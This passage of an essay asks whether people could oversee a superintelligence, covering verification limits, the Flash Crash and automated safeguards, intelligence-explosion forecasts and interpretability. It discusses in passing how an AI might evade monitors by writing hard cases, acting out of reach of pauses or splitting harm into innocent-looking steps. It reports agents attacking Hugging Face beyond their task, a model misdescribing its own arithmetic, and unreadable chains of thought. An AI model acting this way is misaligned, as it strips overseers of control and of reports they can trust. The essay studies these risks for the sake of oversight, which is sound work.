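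Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that formal verification, the field that produces such proofs, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs. A superintelligence, they said, would need a general programming language and would take the state of the world as its input. Yet seL4 is written in C, which is a general programming language. Researchers could verify it because its developers had written it with the proof in mind.

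An example from the containment paper also turned out to support CSER. Among simple machines with a given number of internal states, a busy beaver is one that leaves the most marks on a blank tape before halting. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, even the five-state case was unsettled, because about 40 machines seemed to run forever but nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of them, using different methods for different machines, and a computer checked the result.

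A modern AI system would be much harder to verify than seL4. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers produced by training, and nobody arranged them to make a proof easy. A proof that the system does no harm would also need a precise definition of harm, which nobody has. (The containment proof avoids this difficulty by assuming a built-in command that harms people.) These obstacles are serious, but they have little to do with the halting problem and would remain even if somebody could solve it.

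### Machines with finite memory

Turing's theorem is about programs with unlimited memory, but every real computer has limited memory. A machine with *m* bits of memory can be in at most 2^*m* different states. If it runs on its own for more than 2^*m* steps, it must return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself forever. So anyone who watches it for 2^*m* steps will know whether it ever halts or performs a forbidden operation.

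The problem is therefore decidable in principle, but this helps very little in practice, because 300 bits have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a phone has many billions of bits. A cleverer checker cannot always avoid the wait either. Pérez-Acle considers programs with a time limit and adapts the trick behind `contrary`. One such program runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. A checker that is never wrong must spend roughly the whole time limit on this program, which is no faster than running the program in isolation and watching.

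Pérez-Acle also measured how often hard cases arise among ordinary programs, by generating 2.2 million short ones at random. Among the longest, a checker that ran each program for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. With 16 steps it missed 2.9%, and with 128 steps none. Hard cases were therefore rare when nobody was trying to produce them. This offers limited reassurance about superintelligence, because an AI trying to evade its overseers would have good reason to write hard cases.

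A gatekeeper can still refuse whatever she cannot verify, but she may have to refuse many programs. Pérez-Acle tested a very simple rule on every possible tiny machine of a certain kind. The rule admits a machine only if it contains no forbidden operation. It never admitted an unsafe machine, and it admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. More sophisticated rules would do better, but for programs without a time limit, no checkable rule can admit every safe program and refuse every unsafe one.

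### Building in the guarantee

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They suggest avoiding the problem by building AI systems from operations already proven to be aligned and requiring the systems always to stop in finite time. Designers would also need a function that captures human values, and Melo and colleagues treat finding one as a separate problem.

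Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, answers that verifying safety remains a problem even when systems are finite. An exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, although it may take impossibly long. But no algorithm can settle whether a safety property holds for all possible finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita thinks overseers need this wider guarantee because an AI that rewrites its own code might turn into any of them. He also proves, under certain conditions, that no algorithm can tell for every system whether it will remain safe after its next rewrite.

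Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. This repeats the mistake of inferring that no individual program can be proved safe because no method can decide safety for all programs. A program could print 1, then rewrite itself to print 2, then 3, and so on. Its behaviour would never stop changing, but it is easy to prove that it would only ever print a number and rewrite itself. Designers could similarly let an AI make only those changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita would say that such an AI is not general, because his definition of a general AI includes unrestricted self-modification. That definition does not settle whether an AI restricted in this way could still be superintelligent.

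Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, draws a more modest conclusion from a similar theorem. He proves that any fixed verifier that never approves a non-compliant case must fail to certify some sufficiently complex compliant ones. He sees this as a reason to ask for a separate proof in each case instead of relying on one verifier for all of them.

### How people misuse the theorems

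The theorems rule out a universal safety checker, one that approves every harmless program and rejects every harmful one. People often cite them in support of much broader claims. CSER wrote its reply partly because many popular summaries presented the containment paper as showing that nobody could design a complex AI system without unintended consequences.

Researchers have made the same mistake. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* infers from Turing's theorem and Kurt Gödel's related theorems about mathematical proof that sufficiently powerful AI models "will exhibit irreducible and unpredictable behavior". But the fact that some programs defeat a given method does not show that any particular AI is one of them.

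Yampolskiy quotes a different overstatement by Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who helped write the containment paper. They wrote that Turing and Alonzo Church, who reached the same result independently, had shown that nobody can ensure an algorithm has certain properties without running it. But the seL4 proof ensured such properties without running the code. A proof is often more useful than a test run for showing that a program will *never* do something, because a program that has behaved well for a million steps may still misbehave on the next.

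CSER argued only that computability theory does not make an AI's behaviour impossible to predict, and it warned that complex programs may still be very hard to predict in practice.

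## Would it act too fast for people to follow?

Overseers could lose control of an AI that took steps faster than they could check them, even if they could tell whether any given step was safe. Vinge's prisoner escapes from his slow-thinking masters for roughly this reason.

People make two separate claims about speed: that a superintelligence would act too fast for anyone to supervise it, and that AI development would move too fast for anyone to prepare for what it produces. The first is about the seconds or hours in which one system acts, while the second is about the months or years between generations of systems. Either could be true without the other. Share-trading programs act in thousandths of a second, but the industry took decades to develop them. And a laboratory might go from a mediocre AI to a superintelligence in a month, even if the new system thought no faster than a person.

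### What a very fast mind could do in an hour

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a speed superintelligence as a mind that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. He compared brain cells with computer chips to show how much faster a machine mind might be. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Signals travel along nerve fibres at no more than about 120 metres a second, but computer components can exchange signals at close to the speed of light.

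These figures do not mean that a computer would think ten million times faster than a person, because the brain has tens of billions of neurons working at once and a processor may need many cycles to imitate what one of them does. Today's language models run on chips with billions of cycles a second, yet they typically write tens or hundreds of words a second, which is much faster than a person but far short of ten million times faster. The comparison shows that biology is far from the physical limit, but it doesn't show how close to that limit anyone can get.

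A mind running at a more modest 1,000 times human speed would do 1,000 hours of thinking, or about 42 days' worth, in each hour. If its overseer took an hour's break, it could do all of that thinking unsupervised.

But most jobs are not all thinking. Suppose a project takes a person ten days, nine of them spent thinking and one spent waiting for a chemical reaction to finish. The fast mind gets through the nine days of thinking in 13 minutes, but it still has to wait a day for the reaction. The project takes a day and 13 minutes, which is only about ten times faster. In general, if a fraction *w* of the work is waiting and the rest goes *k* times faster, then

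overall speed-up = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*k*)

With *w* = 0.1, the overall speedup is 9.9 when *k* is 1,000, and it stays below 10 even when *k* is a million. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The result depends heavily on *w*. If waiting is only 1% of the job, a mind 1,000 times faster finishes the job about 91 times as fast.

Max More, a philosopher in Hanson's 1998 symposium, had made this argument without the formula. He wrote that even a superfast mind would have to run experiments and wait for the results, and would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organizations. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganize their work around the machines. He expected a "Surge, not a Singularity". In the email discussion that followed, Finney worried about "social shear", in which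 new ideas would leave the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them. Hanson replied that economic growth had long been like this, and that there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, developed a similar view in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel laureate, each working ten to a hundred times faster than a person. They would still be held back by limits such as the fixed speed at which cells and animals grow, shortages of data, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He guessed that such AI might fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, which is again a speed-up of about ten. Amodei also thought that the AI would find ways around some of these obstacles over time, for example by inventing laboratory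 methods that replace slow experiments on animals. In the formula, this would reduce *w*, in addition to any increase in *k*.

These arguments are good reasons to doubt that a superintelligence could transform the physical world overnight, but they are less reassuring about whether people could supervise it. Overseers gain time only when the AI has to wait for something, and an AI that is copying files, moving money or breaking into a computer hardly has to wait. It can also work on other things while an experiment runs. To prevent irreversible harm, an overseer has to react between the first sign of trouble and the harm itself. Whether she has enough time depends on the action, and existing software already performs some actions too fast for her to react.

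### The Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and then largely recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of the two federal market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed what happened in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

An investment company sold 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling share prices. E-Minis are futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the company could have managed the sale by hand, but chose a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, while an earlier one of the same size, done partly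 by hand, had taken the company more than five hours.

Some of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs hold what they buy only briefly. When these programs began selling the contracts to one another, trading volume rose sharply, although hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts. Under the rule, higher volume made the investment company's program sell faster, which pushed the price down further.

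| Time (p.m.) | What happened to the E-Mini |
| --- | --- |
| 2:32 | The selling program starts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | It falls by another 1.7% in 15 seconds |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard stops trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:51 | The selling program finishes |

Nobody could have diagnosed the problem and intervened during those 15 seconds. The safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where E-Minis trade, stopped trading when waiting orders would have pushed the price beyond a set range. Its designers only had to decide in advance what kind of sudden fall called for a pause, without foreseeing this particular crash.

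A single event cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, but prices did not recover simply because the selling stopped. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that the program kept selling into a rising market for more than five minutes after the pause. The CFTC and SEC staffs concluded that the pause had given traders time to reassess. Drum (2010), a journalist, found it "kinda scary" that all this no longer happened at human speeds. That is a fair reaction to the crash, but the safeguard also worked faster than people can, and it would have been useless otherwise.

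Other safeguards made things worse. Many trading firms had their own automatic pauses, which withdrew them from the market when prices moved strangely. Each pause was sensible for the firm that used it, but when many firms withdrew at once, hardly any buyers were left. The E-Mini pause did not prevent this second crisis, in which some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. The SEC then approved a rule that gave people time to think by stopping trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five.

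The Flash Crash shows that people can supervise a process they cannot follow by choosing a limit in advance and having a program enforce it at the process's own speed. Automated monitoring of AI uses the same idea. Software watches a system's actions and stops it, or alerts a person, when something looks wrong. Overseers can also slow the system down by requiring it to get permission before doing anything hard to undo. But false alarms waste time, and a company whose AI waits for permission may lose business to one whose AI does not.

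The exchange had advantages that the overseers of a superintelligence might lack. All E-Mini trades had to go through the exchange's computers, trouble showed up in a single number, and none of the trading programs was trying to get around the pause. A superintelligence that wanted to avoid a limit might act where nobody could pause it, or do its damage in steps too small to set off the alarm. Having another AI do the monitoring would solve the problem of speed, but the overseers would then have to trust that AI. Detection can also be slow for reasons other than the speed of machines. In July 2026, OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

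### Would AI development speed itself up?

The second claim usually rests on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves itself very quickly, from a soft one. In September 1998 he ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely future. He ranked a future with no singularity second, because people might never learn to manage such complex software.

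Bostrom's 2014 book put the idea into an equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the system does its own research, optimization power grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance also stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, so each doubling takes the same time. For each doubling to take less time than the last, optimization power must grow faster than intelligence, or recalcitrance must fall.

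Bostrom considered a case in which improving an AI system gets easier, so that people making a constant effort double its capacity every 18 months. The system then starts to contribute effort of its own. Thorstad (2022) reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that, on this model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures follow if the system contributes as much effort as the people at the start. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the model must fail at some point. The dispute is whether it fails before or after the system has become far more intelligent than people.

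David Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks the argument fails early. He argues that sustained growth of this kind is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence, which its defenders have not supplied. Bostrom based his assumptions of constant effort and an 18-month doubling time on the history of computer chips. But according to the economists Thorstad cites, the research effort needed to keep chips improving at that rate had risen eighteenfold since 1971, whereas Bostrom's model requires the work to become easier.

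Thorstad thinks this is what usually happens. Researchers find the easiest ideas first and have to work harder for the rest. In the 1950s a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it led to less than one. An AI might be a better researcher than any person, but it would have to search among the same remaining ideas. He adds that a single step that can't be sped up would hold back the whole process, which is Amdahl's law again, and that energy, money and the size of atoms all set limits.

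His last objection is that intelligence does not grow in proportion to computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, and nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in Elo rating. The Elo evidence is weaker than it looks, because a linear rise in a program's rating is an exponential rise in its odds of winning. Whether progress in intelligence looks fast or slow depends a good deal on how it is measured, and there is no agreed measure.

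Diminishing returns do not rule out an explosion either. Commenters on Riley Harris's summary of the paper pointed out that standard economic models can produce accelerating growth even when ideas get steadily harder to find, provided that AI can replace human workers and that growth pays for more AI. For example, if each improvement to an AI doubles the amount of research it can do, but the next improvement needs 50% more work, each improvement takes three quarters as long as the one before. If the first took 100 days, the next three would take about 75, 56 and 42, and an infinite series of improvements would take 400 days in total. But if each improvement needed three times as much work as the last, the second would take 150 days and the third 225, and progress would keep slowing down.

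So the question is whether research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of the research. One defender of Thorstad replied that Thorstad had never called diminishing returns decisive. He had asked for a strong positive argument that could outweigh them, and in 2022 there was very little data to build one from.

### The measurements of 2026

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems' abilities, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025. A correction in March lowered the recent figures by up to 20%. METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with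 about every seven months since 2019.

Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in the spring of 2026, scored at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its present tasks are long enough. The test therefore cannot show whether the trend has since continued, sped up or stopped.

Thorstad had invited believers in an intelligence explosion to name a measure that showed consistent exponential growth, and time horizons are a reasonable candidate. But companies were also adding staff and computing power exponentially, so the growth in time horizons does not by itself show that AI was speeding up AI research.

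The best evidence about that comes from inside the companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) brings much of it together. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They report that the share of approved code at Anthropic written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI carried out with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The second figure is Anthropic's estimate, made using its own models. Willison (2026) noticed in an OpenAI chart that the median researcher's daily spending on AI there rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

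These figures measure how much AI the companies use, not the pace of their progress. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of that pace. Companies could use AI heavily without doubling their pace, because if writing code used to take half of a researcher's time, an AI that wrote all of it instantly would make her only twice as fast.

The work that AI takes over may also be the easier part. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, starting with the lowest branches. METR tested this on a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Participants had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work. The Decoder reports that METR gave six AI models the heavily optimized program and up to $10,000 each to improve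 it, and that they made only small contributions.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to calculate whether AI progress could now speed itself up. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it means that progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding people and computers. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The argument goes round in a loop:

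1. A new model scores one point higher than the last.
2. Researchers who use it get more done, by some percentage *x*.
3. On past trends, *x*% more research effort makes AI algorithms about *x*% more efficient.
4. It takes about 15% more efficiency to raise the next model's score by one point.

If *x* is at least 15, each point gained leads to at least one more, and progress accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that *x* has been about 9 since coding agents arrived, based on what engineers say about how much AI helps them. On that estimate, each point leads to only about 0.6 of another, so companies still have to add people and computers to keep up the pace. They also found signs that *x* was rising.

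These numbers are very rough. Two members of the team called the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026). They also said that they did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Chan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the present but are more worried about what comes next. They define *r* as the growth of research output relative to the growth of research effort, and cite estimates from three areas of AI research that range from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* is above 1, fully automated research accelerates despite diminishing returns. If *r* stayed in the estimated range and nothing else slowed it down, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

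Step 3 of the loop above assumes a value of 1 for much the same quantity. If the value is 1.5, the threshold falls from 15% to about 10%, and if it is 1.9, the threshold falls to 8%, which is below the estimated 9%. The conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends on a poorly known number, although the two sets of estimates come from different data and do not fit together exactly.

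"Nothing else got in the way" is also a large assumption. Chan and colleagues list several things that might:

- Experiments need computing power, and may need more of it as models grow.
- Useful data may run short, especially in fields like biology where feedback is slow.
- Some research tasks may resist automation.
- Training a leading model can take three months or more, however clever the researchers are.

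They call the evidence on computing power mixed, and say they have no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs would matter. More described the same kinds of obstacle in 1998, and the argument about them is still mostly theoretical. Chan and colleagues nevertheless take seriously the possibility that AI research will be fully automated within a few years. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will be able to carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

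Other forecasters expect an intelligence explosion sooner. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Such dates change considerably, as the words "After All" indicate.

### Time to prepare

An explosion in AI research need not bring equally sudden change elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. AI could improve rapidly at the narrow ones without doing so at the broad ones. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which, as More would have expected, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years.

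But slow processes in the world can also hold back the people who have to respond. Chan and colleagues give the example of an AI that speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person after another. Laws and international agreements also take time. If AI capabilities came to advance as much in five weeks as they now do in a year, they would make about twenty years' worth of today's progress during a two-year legislative process.

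Waiting for clear signs of an explosion before preparing would be risky too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI self-improvement like the spread of a disease, with a reproduction number for how many further improvements of the same size each improvement leads to. In this model the number can rise above 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, much as an epidemic can be growing while cases are still few. Progress can also be fast when the number is below 1, because companies are spending more. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish figures that would help distinguish these cases, such as how they divide their research budgets between people and computing power.

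AI development can move faster than people can prepare for it, even without an intelligence explosion. METR's tests reached their limit while progress still depended on people and money. Tests with longer tasks are slow to build because someone has to find out how long the tasks take a person. Slowing development, as some AI executives have proposed, would give overseers more time to build these tests. Otherwise, they will increasingly have to judge new systems by what they learned from older and weaker ones.

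## Would its mind be too unlike ours to understand?

Overseers can apply what they learned from older systems to a new one only if it works in much the same way. People rely on a similar assumption when they predict each other. A taxi passenger can guess what her driver will do partly because she can imagine herself at the wheel. If a superintelligence resembles neither people nor earlier AI systems, experience with either could mislead its overseers.

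Writers give three main reasons to expect a superintelligence's mind to be unlike ours. They argue that human minds are a tiny sample of the minds that could exist, that training produces preferences nobody intended, and that engineers don't design an AI's way of thinking, so they can't be sure how it will behave in unfamiliar situations. Even if all three claims are true, people might still be able to study such a mind and come to understand it.

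### The space of possible minds

In a 1984 essay, the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed mapping the "space of possible minds", which would include animals and machines as well as people. He expected to find many separate differences, because a system can have one ability and lack another. He rejected both the idea of a single line between things with minds and things without them and the idea of a smooth scale from one to the other.

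Yudkowsky used the same picture in 2008 to warn against treating AI as a kind of person. All humans have nearly the same brain design, so imagining oneself in another person's place usually works well, and people do it without noticing. He illustrated the mistake of extending this to other minds with old science-fiction magazine covers that show a monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found her attractive and did not consider whether a creature with a different evolutionary history would. In Yudkowsky's view, "AI" covers a far larger region of the space of possible minds than "human" does, and two AIs might differ from each other more than either differs from us.

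*The Problem* (2024), which sets out the position of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, adds that evolution has only begun to explore the possible designs for intelligent minds, and that accidents of biology have held it back. For example, a wider birth canal would allow bigger brains but make it harder to walk upright, a trade-off that engineers do not face.

The space of possible minds is clearly large, but we can infer little from its size about where a particular AI will be in it. Most possible sequences of letters are gibberish, but books in shops almost never are, because authors don't choose letters at random. AI companies don't choose minds at random either, since they begin by training a language model on a vast amount of human writing. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that this training plausibly gives models many human-like ways of representing the world, since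 they have to learn early on what people mean by words like "honesty" and "harmlessness".

A con artist can understand what honesty means without being honest. Human text therefore gives some reason to expect AIs to share our concepts, but less reason to expect them to share our goals. Yudkowsky's point also counts against confident pessimism. If the space of possible AIs is so large that almost any claim about all of them is false, then the claim that all of them would be incomprehensible is probably false too.

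### Ice cream, bear fat and evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares make a more specific argument about how training shapes goals. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might end up caring about red barns, or it might instead like moving its arm smoothly, seeing bright colours or getting approving looks. Any of these goals would lead it to paint the barn, so watching it paint would not reveal which it had. If it later became much more intelligent, or its circumstances changed, the different goals might lead it to do very different things.

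Their main evidence is evolution, which "trained" humans to reproduce. Humans did reproduce, but they acquired desires that only tended to lead to children, and contraception later let them satisfy some of those desires without having children. When sperm banks opened, men could have hundreds of offspring with almost no effort or expense, but few were interested.

Food is the best-known case. *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025) describes the book's version, in which aliens watch humans evolve. They know that human taste buds respond to nutrients that supply energy, so they predict that people will want bear fat with honey and salt flakes. People eat ice cream instead. Volunteers later tried the bear fat dish. Of the six who filled in a survey, three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one rated them equal. All six had chosen to try it, so the result is weak evidence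 about people in general, but it does suggest that the aliens' prediction was not bad. They failed to name ice cream, but they could have predicted that people would like sweet, fatty, salty food.

The artificial sweetener sucralose is a better example for Yudkowsky and Soares. It tastes sweet but provides almost no energy, so people who choose it satisfy their desire for sweetness without getting the energy that the desire evolved to make them seek. An alien who correctly predicted that humans would like sweetness might still have been surprised that they would go to such trouble to avoid the calories.

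Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the comparison with evolution. They run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and wrote the essay to answer critics who say this work will destroy the world. Their main objection is that natural selection can act only on genes. A human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, much less than a brain does, and contains nothing the person learned during life. Evolution therefore affects adult motives only indirectly, by building a brain that then learns for itself. Gradient descent, the algorithm used to train a model, instead directly adjusts all the internal numbers that produce its behaviour.

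Barnett and colleagues think this makes training more like a person's upbringing than like evolution. They argue that if everyone in a society thinks it is immoral to lend money at interest, a child who grows up there will reliably come to think so too.

In *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Quintin Pope argues that evolution could not have made early humans value genetic fitness directly, because they had no concept of it, whereas AI models encounter human values throughout their training. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* suggests comparing AI training to dog breeding instead of evolution, because a breeder, unlike nature, selects for a purpose.

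Not everyone accepts that the two processes are so different. *Genes did misalignment first*, by a writer with a doctorate in evolutionary biology, treats both as optimization algorithms and cites work on the conditions under which they are equivalent. The comparison with upbringing does not clearly favour optimism either. In a point-by-point reply to Barnett and colleagues on LessWrong, S.K. observes that societies which strongly condemned extramarital sex never managed to prevent it. Medieval Christians condemned lending at interest, but their descendants came to accept it as commerce grew. Their upbringing worked as long as circumstances stayed roughly the same, and Yudkowsky and Soares would grant only that AI training works in the same limited way.

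The philosopher William MacAskill points out that developers have other advantages over evolution. They can test a model in many situations, including ones designed to provoke bad behaviour, and they can examine its workings and retrain it. Defenders of the evolution analogy answer that some situations are impossible to test. For example, no experiment could show how a person would behave as emperor of the galaxy, because no subject would believe they really held that position.

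Barnett and colleagues are right that gradient descent gives developers far more control than evolution had over human desires. But that control is greatest in the situations developers train for, and the dispute about superintelligence is mostly about situations they don't train for.

### "Grown more than designed"

Pachocki makes this the central difficulty in *An Alien Mind*, without using the analogy to evolution. In machine learning, a model generalizes when it applies what it learned in training to new cases. A child who has learned not to take a classmate's pencil usually understands, without being taught separately, that she shouldn't take his lunch. Pachocki argues that people cannot count on an AI to generalize in the same way, because a different process produced it.

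He describes AI as "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple adjustment an enormous number of times, which produces a very complex system. They can identify small mechanisms inside it, as neuroscientists can in brains, but cannot fully explain what it does. He calls OpenAI's largest training runs experiments, and says that the results sometimes surprise the people who run them and become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

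Pachocki describes two ways companies currently train models for alignment. In the first, another AI usually compares a model's actions with a written set of principles and rewards the model accordingly. This works well in typical cases but depends on training that covers the right situations. The second tries to build on good patterns of thought that the model picked up from human writing, but heavy training on hard goals can teach the model to distort those patterns to justify whatever achieves the goal.

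The attack on Hugging Face is an example of uneven generalization. According to Pachocki, the OpenAI agents respected a limit against manipulating people, yet took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. Someone who knew only that the agents would not manipulate people might well have expected them to respect the other limits too.

Pachocki says there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalize, and that people are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Despite his title, he does not claim that a superintelligence is beyond human understanding. He also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor. That is his company's judgement of its own product, but if it is right, developers can improve how a model generalizes before they fully understand it.

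### Goldfish, ants and universal explainers

Vinge makes a much stronger claim when he compares people to goldfish, as does Leahy when he compares them to ants. A goldfish will never understand a tax return, no matter how much time it has. If people were equally unable to understand a superintelligence, more research would not help them.

These comparisons place all minds on a ladder and assume that a creature low on it cannot understand one much higher up. Hanson replied in 1998 that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly, which implies that one step on the ladder is especially important. He wrote that theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between systems that can express a wide range of claims and far more limited ones. He thought humans had taken that step when they acquired general language. He thought a mind above ours might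 use concepts that nobody has developed yet, but saw little reason to think it could not explain them to us. He cited quantum computers, which people had learned a great deal about after only a few years of serious attention.

Another contributor to the symposium said that a superhuman mind would differ from a human one as a newer computer, with more memory and a faster processor, differs from an old one. He contrasted this with a difference in kind, such as that between a computer and a wristwatch. He admitted, however, that some ideas might be too big to fit in a human head.

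The physicist David Deutsch gave the most ambitious version of this argument in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. It can be put in four steps:

1. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory.
2. A person with pencil and paper is, among other things, such a computer.
3. A superintelligence would also be a program running on a computer.
4. So it could differ from people only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with technology.

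A clerk could work through Deep Blue's calculations by hand without understanding the program. Deutsch therefore needs the further claim that people are "universal explainers", able to grasp any explanation that anyone could grasp. The history of science gives this some support, since people have come to understand quantum mechanics and curved space, which have nothing to do with the problems their ancestors faced. But nobody has proved the claim, and the historical evidence is biased because it includes only explanations that people were able to find.

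Even if Deutsch is right, speed and memory may matter more than his argument suggests. Psychologists estimate that people can hold only about four separate items in mind at once. People get round this limit by writing things down and dividing up the work. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large area of algebra. It runs to more than 10,000 pages, and probably nobody has read all of it. Hanson found examples like this encouraging, because groups of people can understand and manage things that no individual can.

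Sometimes dividing up the work is not enough. In 2016 three computer scientists settled whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. The colouring is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, but impossible once 7,825 is included. The proof was about 200 terabytes long because a computer had to rule out an enormous number of cases. A teenager can understand any single case, but no person can read them all, and nobody knows a shorter argument that explains why the limit is 7,824.

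A superintelligence's reasons for an action might be like that proof, with each part clear but the whole too big to take in. Dividing the reasons among many overseers would carry a risk that mathematicians do not face, because a harmful plan could consist of parts that each look innocent, and only somebody who saw how they fitted together would object. Overseers also need to understand an action before it does damage, whereas Deutsch argues only that people could understand it eventually.

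### What researchers find inside the models

Researchers can study the workings of today's models directly, rather than relying on comparisons with goldfish and ants. This field is called interpretability. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One set of internal components estimated the total, while another worked out that the last digit was 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

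An overseer who relied on the model's own account would have been wrong about what it did. That is a serious problem for oversight, but people also misreport the reasons for their choices. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the right, but they said they chose it for its quality and denied that its position had influenced them. The model's real method was not hard to understand once the researchers studying it had found it. They also found that the model used some of the same internal components for an idea, such as the opposite of "small", whether the question was in English, French or Chinese.

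The researchers said that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some of the rest may also have simple explanations that better tools would reveal, but the result does not guarantee that.

Overseers can also read the chain of thought, the text that many models write while they work through a problem. In 2025, Arun Jose examined the chains of thought of 14 reasoning models. Models trained to reason by being rewarded for correct answers, except Claude models, often wrote passages that neither people nor AI monitors could follow, then gave a readable final answer. Their reasoning was harder to read on harder questions. When Jose made one model answer using only the readable parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53%, so the unreadable parts seemed to help it reach correct answers. But when he had models attempt the same question many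 times, their less readable attempts were no more accurate than the others. Unreadable text may therefore be partly a by-product of training, and does not necessarily express thoughts too advanced for people.

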